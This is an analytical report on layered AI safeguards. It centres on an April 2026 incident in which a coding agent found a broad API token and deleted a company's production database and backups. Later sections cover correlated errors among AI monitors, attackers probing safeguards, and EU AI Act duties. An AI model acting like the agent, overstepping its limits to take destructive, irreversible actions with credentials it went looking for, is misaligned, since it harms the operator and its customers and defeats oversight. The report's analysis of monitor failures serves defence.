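On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it. The agent was doing ordinary paid work and used a valid credential, whereas the models in Irregular's tests had reached strangers' systems through a connection that should have been closed.

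### Nine seconds and two days

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched PocketOS's files and found an *API token*, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data that customers relied on. The command deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

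PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the two men made contact on Sunday, and Railway restored everything within 30 minutes. So most of the two days seems to have passed before the right person took up the case. Crane is inconsistent about Cooper's response, though, because he quotes an early reply from Cooper in his post and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

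Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the command and the stored token, but not about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer, while Railway held separate "disaster backups" offsite. Railway recovered the data, so some other copy existed, but only Railway can say which one it used.

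Crane is the only source for the agent's task, the nine seconds and the token's original purpose. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either, so the account of what happened inside the coding tool comes from its customer.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* objects that a language model produces a plausible answer from the text it is given, which included the rules, and cannot report its own reasons. The objection is fair, so the answer is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though it is better evidence of what the rules said. The rule the agent quoted banned destructive *git* commands, which alter the stored history of a project's code.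 Deleting a volume at Railway is far more destructive, but it isn't a git command, so that rule did not literally cover it.

### What each party could see and block

| Party | Could see | Could block | Seems to have assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | The text that Cursor sent to the model | The proposal to delete, through the model's training | The tool and the host would limit the damage from a model's mistake |
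| Cursor, tool vendor | The command before it ran | Any command, by refusing it or asking a person | The customer would keep dangerous credentials away from the agent |
| Railway, hosting vendor | Which environment the volume belonged to and how much access the token had | The deletion, or at least its finality | Anyone with a valid token meant what they asked for |
| PocketOS, operator | The agent's task, its own files and Railway's documentation | The agent's access to the token | The token could only change web domains, and the vendors' safeguards would hold |

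The assumptions for Anthropic and Cursor are inferences from how their products work. The other two come from the parties' own accounts. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, has always carried out any authenticated request. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

No party had all the facts. Railway's systems had data showing that this was a production volume, but Railway had no indication that nobody wanted it deleted. PocketOS's staff did not want it deleted but did not know that the agent was about to delete it. Cursor handled the command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

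Cooper first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals", or automated tests of AI behaviour, for it. Abdelwahab mentions such tests only for Railway's own agent. If Cooper meant those, his process model was wrong, because those tests could not cover another company's agent that sent commands straight to the API.

It is also unclear what Cursor was supposed to do. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. According to The Daily WTF, the terms are narrower for outside services connected through MCP, a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Cursor asks a person to approve each action unless the customer has exempted the service, and The Daily WTF suspects that PocketOS had switched such protections off. But the agent sent its command with curl, a program for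 making web requests, so the MCP terms may not have applied. Crane's post does not specify whether Cursor needed approval to run programs like curl.

### "Delete data" as a control action

STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin's method for finding unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, can be applied to the single action "delete data". The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of the rental firms' records. The hazardous state is having no restorable copy of them.

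| Unsafe case | What happened in April | Safety constraint | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes data when it should not | It deleted a production volume to fix a login in staging | The agent must not be able to reach any credential that can delete production data | PocketOS |
| Nobody approves the deletion | The agent sent the command without asking anyone | The tool must not run a command that deletes hosted data until a person has approved it | Cursor |
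| A party approves without the facts | Railway's API accepted the token as sufficient proof of intent | Whoever approves must first see the environment, the services using the volume and what will happen to its backups | Railway |
| The deletion becomes final once the host has the command | PocketOS could neither cancel it nor undo it | The host must keep the volume and its backups restorable for a fixed period, which no token can shorten | Railway |

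The agent's access to the token involved an authority mismatch, because PocketOS thought a token created for managing domains could only manage domains. PocketOS can meet its constraint without Railway's help by running the agent in an environment where the agent cannot read the token.

The missing approval was an authority gap. Cursor's constraint is the hardest of the four to enforce, because the tool must detect a deletion among many possible commands, including requests to services it has no information about. Asking a person to approve every command that sends a credential to an outside service would be cruder but more reliable.

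Requiring approval would have achieved little unless the approver knew what the volume was. If Cursor had shown the command to someone at PocketOS, that person would have seen an unfamiliar volume number during a job in staging, and might well have said yes. Railway held the information the approver needed, so Cursor's constraint, asking for approval, depends on Railway's, supplying that information. An analyst who studied only Cursor or only Railway could easily miss this dependence.

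The last case is a problem of authority transfer. Once Railway accepted the command, PocketOS had no control over the data but still bore the loss.

Anthropic owns none of the four constraints. Training a model to ask before it deletes anything would reduce the risk in every case, but Anthropic cannot guarantee that the model will ask. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 reruns, even an explicit reminder soon lost much of its effect. Crane similarly calls written instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

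The analysis would have been much harder to write in March. It also gives no role to the rental firms, which had the most to lose but no control.

### Why one token was enough

Anyone who held the token, whether an agent, a faulty script, a careless employee or a thief, could delete the volume without anyone else's agreement. The model's training, Cursor's rules, the token's permissions, Railway's deletion delay and the backups resemble layers in the Swiss cheese model, but a wrong deletion did not have to get through all five. The token created an any-can-act arrangement, in which each extra holder adds another way for a wrong deletion to happen.

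The layers covered different routes to the same action. The model's training and Cursor's rules applied only to commands sent through Cursor. Railway's delay, introduced the previous August, gave customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, 2025). It applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. A deletion sent through the API took effect at once.

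A calculation with invented figures shows how much the unguarded route matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 wrong deletions made through the dashboard becomes permanent, against 1 in 10 through the API, and that a tenth of all wrong deletions go through the API. The share that becomes permanent is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1 in 92.

A perfect dashboard would improve this only to 1 in 100. If agents take over more of the work and half of the wrong deletions go through the API, the share rises to about 1 in 20, even though neither route has changed. Abdelwahab says agents do tend to use the API and MCP. The unguarded API was a latent condition, in Reason's sense, that became more dangerous as more agents used the platform.

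### Permissions, confirmation, delay and backups

Narrow permissions are meant to make a wrong deletion impossible. Railway lets customers limit what a token can access, although Crane says it does not. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment. Railway also has a separate login method for outside apps. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens did not make the choice of token obvious.

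He adds that "the right scope existed", which is only partly true. The Daily WTF tried creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment, so a token for managing production domains could still delete production data. Cooper also pointed to Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. Railway had released it three weeks before the deletion, and the feature's two policies restricted public network access, not deletion.

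A narrow token does not help if the agent can find a broader one. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* raises this objection and reports that this recently happened to one of its author's clients. It recommends tokens that expire quickly and a *sandbox*, a restricted space where the agent can see only some files, though this also makes the agent less useful.

Crane's preferred fix is a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF replies that most cloud providers don't require this, because they assume that a caller with proper credentials means the request. O'Reilly objects that companies use APIs to automate their work. A script that clears test volumes every night cannot answer a text message. That is a good reason not to require confirmation for everything, but it is less convincing for a production volume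 in use, which a company rarely deletes on purpose. Confirmation also becomes less effective with repetition, since people who approve hundreds of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. Railway holds destructive changes by its own agent for a user to review, but it did not extend this to the API in its response to the incident.

Railway instead applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. It had made this change by 28 April and announced it to customers on 1 May (Railway, 2026). It now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay works equally well against an agent, a script or a thief, because nobody has to judge whether a request is genuine. In Perrow's terms, it loosens a tightly coupled step, which matters because agents act too fast for anyone to interrupt them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported another case in September, in which an agent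 running on Anthropic's tool Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is permanently gone by Sunday afternoon, and a firm that closes for the weekend might not find out until Monday. The delay also covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping it, which erases the contents and keeps the volume. A customer who had replaced a database volume by accident was told this on Railway's forum in May (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*).

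Backups protect against such gaps only if the same command cannot destroy them. This command could destroy Railway's backups, so the shared portion of failures for it was 100%. A February copy of Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted all its backups, and before the incident a customer, tlonny, had asked how to prevent this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. In August 2026 the documentation still carried the warning and advised customers to export separate copies. An exported copy is only as recent as the last export, and the agent must not have access to the credential for it.

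Railway has since added *point-in-time recovery*, which rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen moment. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) notes that the restored version is a separate service, so a mistaken restore does not overwrite the original. The same update lets agents connect through a developer's existing login, which is convenient but makes that login's permissions more important.

If Railway could have had only one of these fixes in April, the delay would have been best, because it would have saved the data without anyone having to judge correctly beforehand. Permissions and confirmation reduce the number of wrong deletions, but both can fail when someone misunderstands what a token or a command will do. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining such measures in *bounded deployment*, where an AI system has limited permissions, isolation and controlled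 access to tools, with human approval for some actions and a way to reverse what the system does. The paper is about critical infrastructure such as power grids, where not every action can be reversed. Deleting a database is easier to reverse, because a host can keep a copy.

### Whether the operator alone was careless

Many people online blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), comes from that reaction. The Daily WTF makes the case in more detail, arguing that PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, did not act on the documentation about backups, and gave too little supervision to a tool with a known record of accidents. PocketOS's three-month-old copy suggests that it once kept backups outside Railway's volume system and then stopped.

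Most of this criticism is fair, but it does not show that PocketOS alone was at fault, nor does The Daily WTF claim this. By Hopkins's distinction, leaving the token in a readable file was necessary for the loss but not sufficient. If the API had already had the dashboard's delay, the same carelessness would have caused a short interruption that could be fixed by clicking "restore". In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but also admitted that the part of the API it used lacked the delay.

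Preventing the loss was also easier for Railway than for its customers. Relying on customers would require every one of them to read the warnings, work out what each token could do, and notice that the API lacked a safeguard the dashboard had. Railway added that safeguard to the API for all of them within four days. This is a good reason to make the host responsible for keeping deletions reversible, however careless a particular customer may be.

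Customers may respond by guarding their tokens less carefully, which would fit Sagan's argument that people who feel protected take less care. That would be a mistake, because an agent with the wrong token may still be able to wipe a volume and its backups together.

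## Shared errors among AI safeguards from different vendors

A company that runs a coding agent like the one at PocketOS could buy an AI monitor from a different developer to inspect each command before it runs. The company might be wrong to treat that monitor as an independent layer. The beta-factor example assumed that 10% of each layer's misses had a shared source, but experiments on AI models suggest a much larger share, even when the models come from different vendors.

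### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public rankings of language models on multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's ranking had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

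| Ranking | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, their accuracy affected how often they gave the same wrong answer more than whether they shared a developer. In a regression on Helm data, two models of average accuracy agreed in about 60% of these cases if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree in about 74%. A hospital that buys the two best checkers on the market may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

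Buyers may also not know how similar two products are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections may be correct, since any competent ranking would put a badly matched applicant near the bottom. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is much less likely to get an interview at one of the other 19 firms than if the firms' rankings were independent.

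Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA. It starts from the agreement that two independent models would reach by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. CAPA refines this score by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

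Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing those of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend.

In another test, nine models marked answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from another developer's model that had scored higher on the multiple-choice version. A monitor with this bias would be more lenient towards an agent whose mistakes it shares.

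Both studies relied mainly on exam questions, which are very different from decisions about drug doses or dangerous commands. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Goel and colleagues did not establish what makes the models similar.

### What a panel of correlated monitors is worth

Suppose that *N* monitors each estimate how dangerous an action is, and the operator averages their estimates. Each estimate has error variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation *r*. In the variance of the sum, each monitor contributes σ² and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives

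variance of the average = σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

Extra monitors shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below *r*σ².

| Monitors | Variance if *r* = 0.6 | Variance if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 5 | 0.68σ² | 0.2σ² |
| Very many | 0.6σ² | close to 0 |

With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of monitors is worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones. (The 60% agreement on Helm is not a correlation of 0.6. It describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, and leaves out how often they are wrong together.)

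Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

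This is one divided by the bracketed term in the variance formula, so it has the same limit. No number of such judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

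These figures may overstate the problem. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items that people disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares vendors more directly. On RewardBench, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, while Google's Gemini models had 0.40 among themselves, so changing provider did not make errors more independent. Mixing stronger and weaker models did help. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five models with freely downloadable weights raised this to 3.83. By Kohli's formula, five more models as correlated as the first six would have brought the total to only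 about 2. However, according to the paper, the panel with the most independent evidence does not always have the most accurate majority vote.

An operator who wants to know how often two layers both miss a hazard needs a different formula. If each misses a share *p* of hazards and their misses have correlation *r*, the joint miss rate is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). For two checks on the pump that each miss 1 wrong dose in 10, a correlation of 0.42 gives

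0.01 + 0.42 × 0.09 = 0.0478, or about 1 in 21.

Two independent checks would both miss 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 55 in the beta-factor example. For that example to reach 1 in 21, the common source would have to cause about 45% of each check's misses. Nobody has shown that models err together on drug doses as often as they do on RewardBench, so the hospital would need to measure how often they do so on its own cases.

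### A floor for monitors that share a source

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) divides the error of each monitor watching an AI agent into a part that all the monitors share and a part specific to that monitor. Averaging the monitors' results reduces only the second part, so the variance of the average error can't fall below the variance of the shared part. The shared part might come from an audit log that every monitor reads, since one falsified log would mislead them all. Adding another monitor that reads the same log would then reduce the average error very little.

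The simple formula assumes that every monitor has the same error variance and every pair the same correlation. The larger model behind it makes further assumptions:

- The agent's risk level follows linear equations with normally distributed noise, except for sudden catastrophes.
- A violation changes the direction in which the risk level drifts, but not how much it fluctuates or how likely a catastrophe is.
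- An adversary can choose the kind of violation that the monitors detect least well.
- The monitors do not take their readings at intervals that happen to hide a regular cycle.

The same paper has a separate result about agents built on one foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath many products. If a fault in that model can affect all the agents together, the average harm in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents does not lower. The audit-log result relies on similar reasoning but is about the agents' monitors. Monitors built on one foundation model would face the variance floor only to the extent that the model gave them a shared error. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and call the paper preliminary, so it shows how a floor arises but does not estimate how high it is.

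Their model also covers dangers that no monitor in a group can detect. Suppose several monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations but none checks their targets. If the agent shifts the same number of operations from a scratch copy to the main version of the code, every monitor will report normal activity. PocketOS lost its data through a similar confusion of targets. Adding more monitors that count operations would not have helped, but one that checked the target might have.

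### A second model or a list of rules

Exam questions and sentence pairs are poor substitutes for the commands that agents run. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. AI judges gave a verdict on each action, and a separate layer compared the action's text with 174 fixed rules.

| Pair of layers | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
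|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from one vendor, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| One of these judges and the rules, which miss 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would produce it. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges in the table are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and the judge paired with the rules is equivalent to 2.1.

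When actions referred to a person are counted as missed, pairs of judges from one vendor were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek, a different vendor, were worth 1.26 to 1.34. Yang found no advantage from mixing vendors among the judges with reliable records. An older judge recorded as GPT-5.5 did slightly better in combination, but its records do not show which version of the model answered.

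Adding the rules to three judges also helped more than adding a fourth judge. Across the different sets of three judges that Yang tried, the rules caught 17 to 28 of the dangerous actions that each set had let through, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

A layer's own score was a poor guide to how much protection it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. A vendor could truthfully advertise that improvement to a customer who already used those judges and would gain no protection from it.

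The rules had some advantages in this test because their designers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and added missing rules after seeing another. On the third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang also says the data do not establish that rules and judges are independent, because the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

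### Attackers look for the holes

The holes in Reason's slices may have common causes, but a hazard such as a wrong dose in a hospital does not search for them. A miss rate measured on ordinary cases describes hazards of this kind. It is much less informative about an attacker, who can keep changing a request until one version gets through.

Suppose that 1 malicious request in 1,000 gets past every layer. A single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has a chance of

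1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. A model that looks for a way past the safeguards creates a similar problem even without a harmful goal, as the agent at PocketOS did when it searched for a usable token.

The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2004 that in security, the adversary is the common cause of failure across layers, because one person can look for whatever weakness the layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) draw on this argument in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards on two small, older language models, using simulated attackers that knew which defence they faced.

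For each pair of safeguards, researchers compared which harmful requests an attacker could get past each one. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair's correlation differed clearly from that baseline. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whatever the defence, so it is unclear how much a vendor could reduce the overlap by designing its safeguard differently.

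How well a safeguard worked also depended on the attack. The best safeguard, a separate model that screened requests and answers, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the complete stack. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the attacker succeeded more often than estimated by combining the safeguards' separate results. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% estimated in the same way.

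Widespread use of one model can also attract attackers. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the reward for finding a flaw may grow with the number of organisations that rely on the model, while the effort needed to find it stays the same. An attacker would have reason to look for shared dependencies like the open connection in Irregular's tests, which exposed four developers by accident.

### Limits that do not depend on a model's judgement

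The best response to these findings is to add layers that don't have to recognise danger. An agent cannot use a token to delete production data if the token lacks that permission, however plausible the agent's reasoning. A pump with a mechanical maximum rate cannot exceed it, whichever model proposes a higher one. Because these limits don't depend on recognising a dangerous request, they don't share an AI monitor's recognition errors. Yang's rules are an intermediate case because they have to match dangerous text. He warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches.

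For irreversible actions, Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no amount of monitoring reduces the risk. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that such an action takes effect instantly and that monitors cannot change its probability. Their practical advice is more useful, because they count a compulsory delay or confirmation step as prevention, since it gives people time to act before the damage is final. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way and protects the customer even if every AI model involved has made the same mistake.

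Different kinds of layer can still fail from a common cause, such as an error in the drug table that all of the pump's checks use. Permissions can also be wider than the company believes, as they were at PocketOS.

Human approval is often less independent of the AI safeguards than it looks. A person who reads only an AI-written summary of a command may accept the model's mistake, and people may check less carefully when they know of other checks. Yang's results show how much can depend on the human reviewer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer. The judge's miss rate was 1.4% if the reviewer stopped them all and 9.8% if the reviewer approved them all. A vendor that reports only the lower figure is taking credit for stopping actions that the operator's staff would still have to stop.

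### Defence in depth in AI safety reports

Developers also layer alignment techniques, the methods they use to train a model to behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies Reason's model to these techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in 10 if they always failed together.

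Dung and Mai argued from the research literature about which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven AI safety techniques. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods train a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. These three had nearly the same weaknesses. All could fail in the same five conditions, for example if a model learned early to pretend to share its developers' aims, or if judging an answer proved no easier than producing one. Developers that rely on the same techniques may therefore sell models with the same weaknesses, though Dung and Mai did not test this.

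They found it more promising to combine debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. Each seemed to cover most of the other's weaknesses, but neither would prevent a model from applying its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

This comparison rests on argument, and counting shared weaknesses does not show how likely any of them is to cause a failure. Some entries in the summary table are also uncertain. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of this method in the table, but write in the text that the systems may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of combinations to test than as an estimate of risk.

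Official documents often use the idea behind the Swiss cheese picture under its engineering name, *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse. They also quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". It makes sense to use several methods if none of them is reliable.

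The experiments support stacking safeguards, but not multiplying their miss rates as if their errors were independent, as is often done. Yang's second judge roughly halved the share of dangerous actions that got through, but an independent judge would have reduced it far more. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that some security guidance recommends stacking on the grounds that different defences probably make unrelated mistakes, and that nobody had measured this for the safeguards concerned. A safety report that shows its layers as separate slices should therefore also include how often they miss the same cases and how the complete stack performs against a deliberate attacker.

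## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act makes specific parties responsible for several of the layers of defence around an AI system. In most of the earlier cases, organisations had divided the layers by contract or habit, and nobody had the job of looking for gaps between them. The Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, including those that sort emergency patients by urgency and those used as safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

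According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the Act defines a *provider* as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. These roles correspond roughly to vendor and operator, although Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that the Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include deployers and others. The match is also loose because a hospital that writes its own triage software is both provider and deployer, while Irregular, the vendor of the test environment in the 2026 security tests, was probably neither.

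### Overseeing, stopping and reporting

Article 14 divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, either by building in the necessary measures or telling the deployer which ones to take. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. Requiring separate checks is important because few of the double checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed on hospital wards were independent.

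The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Stopping is an any-can-act arrangement because the deployer can suspend use without the provider's agreement.

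After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 53 requires the company that makes a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. Makers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

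These articles apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, information about general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73, incident reports by providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for systems with a listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
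| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for systems that are high-risk under product law | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date of August 2026 unchanged, and Article 73, on incident reporting, still applies from that date. The reporting duty has therefore taken effect before the rules that define a high-risk system, and before any deployer has a duty to tell the provider about an incident. Reporting may have little practical effect until December 2027.

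If the first copy of a system reached the market before the relevant date, the rules do not apply to it until somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

### A triage system with a new purpose

Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A software company built the system on another company's language model. A year later, the hospital reconfigures it so that patients with the lowest scores go home without seeing a doctor. A wrongly low score used to mean a longer wait, but now it may mean no treatment.

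The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a deployer or other third party responsible as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The triage system was high-risk from the start, so the hospital becomes the provider through substantial modification. Substantial modification, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, includes an unplanned change that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

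| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The software company, before it sells the system | The hospital, for the new purpose |
| Monitor | The hospital in daily use, and the software company across its customers | The hospital, in both roles |
| Stop | The hospital suspends use, and the software company corrects or withdraws a faulty system | The hospital, in both roles |
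| Report | The hospital tells the software company and the authorities, and the software company files a report | The hospital files the report |

The hospital is now both provider and deployer. Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* says to expect this whenever an organisation modifies a system and then uses it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists some of the provider's duties, such as taking the system through a conformity assessment, declaring that it complies with the Act and affixing the CE mark. Few hospitals could do this without the software company's help.

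The Omnibus made that help more specific. The software company is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The triage company presumably cannot use this exemption, because its system was already high-risk. The vendor of an ordinary chatbot could, and a hospital that turned the chatbot into a triage tool would then have to prove the tool's safety without the vendor's help. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a similar disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude high-risk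 uses if the provider's marketing promotes them, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The result is less clear if the staff leave the software alone but start sending low-scoring patients home. A substantial modification is "a change to an AI system", and here only the hospital's practice has changed. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the provider's description of the intended use defines a system's purpose. On that reading, the hospital would still be a deployer, though it would have broken the instructions, and nobody would have a duty to test the new use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on the division of responsibilities between companies.

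Triage software may also count as a medical device. Article 73 then requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the separate rules for medical devices govern reports of a patient's death. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 25. The hospital's duties could therefore change again before they take effect.

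### Information that somebody else holds

After the change, the hospital has to assess a system whose central component belongs to a company it may never have dealt with. Article 53 requires the model company to inform those who intend to integrate its model into their systems. The software company is clearly entitled to this information, but a hospital that alters a finished product may not be.

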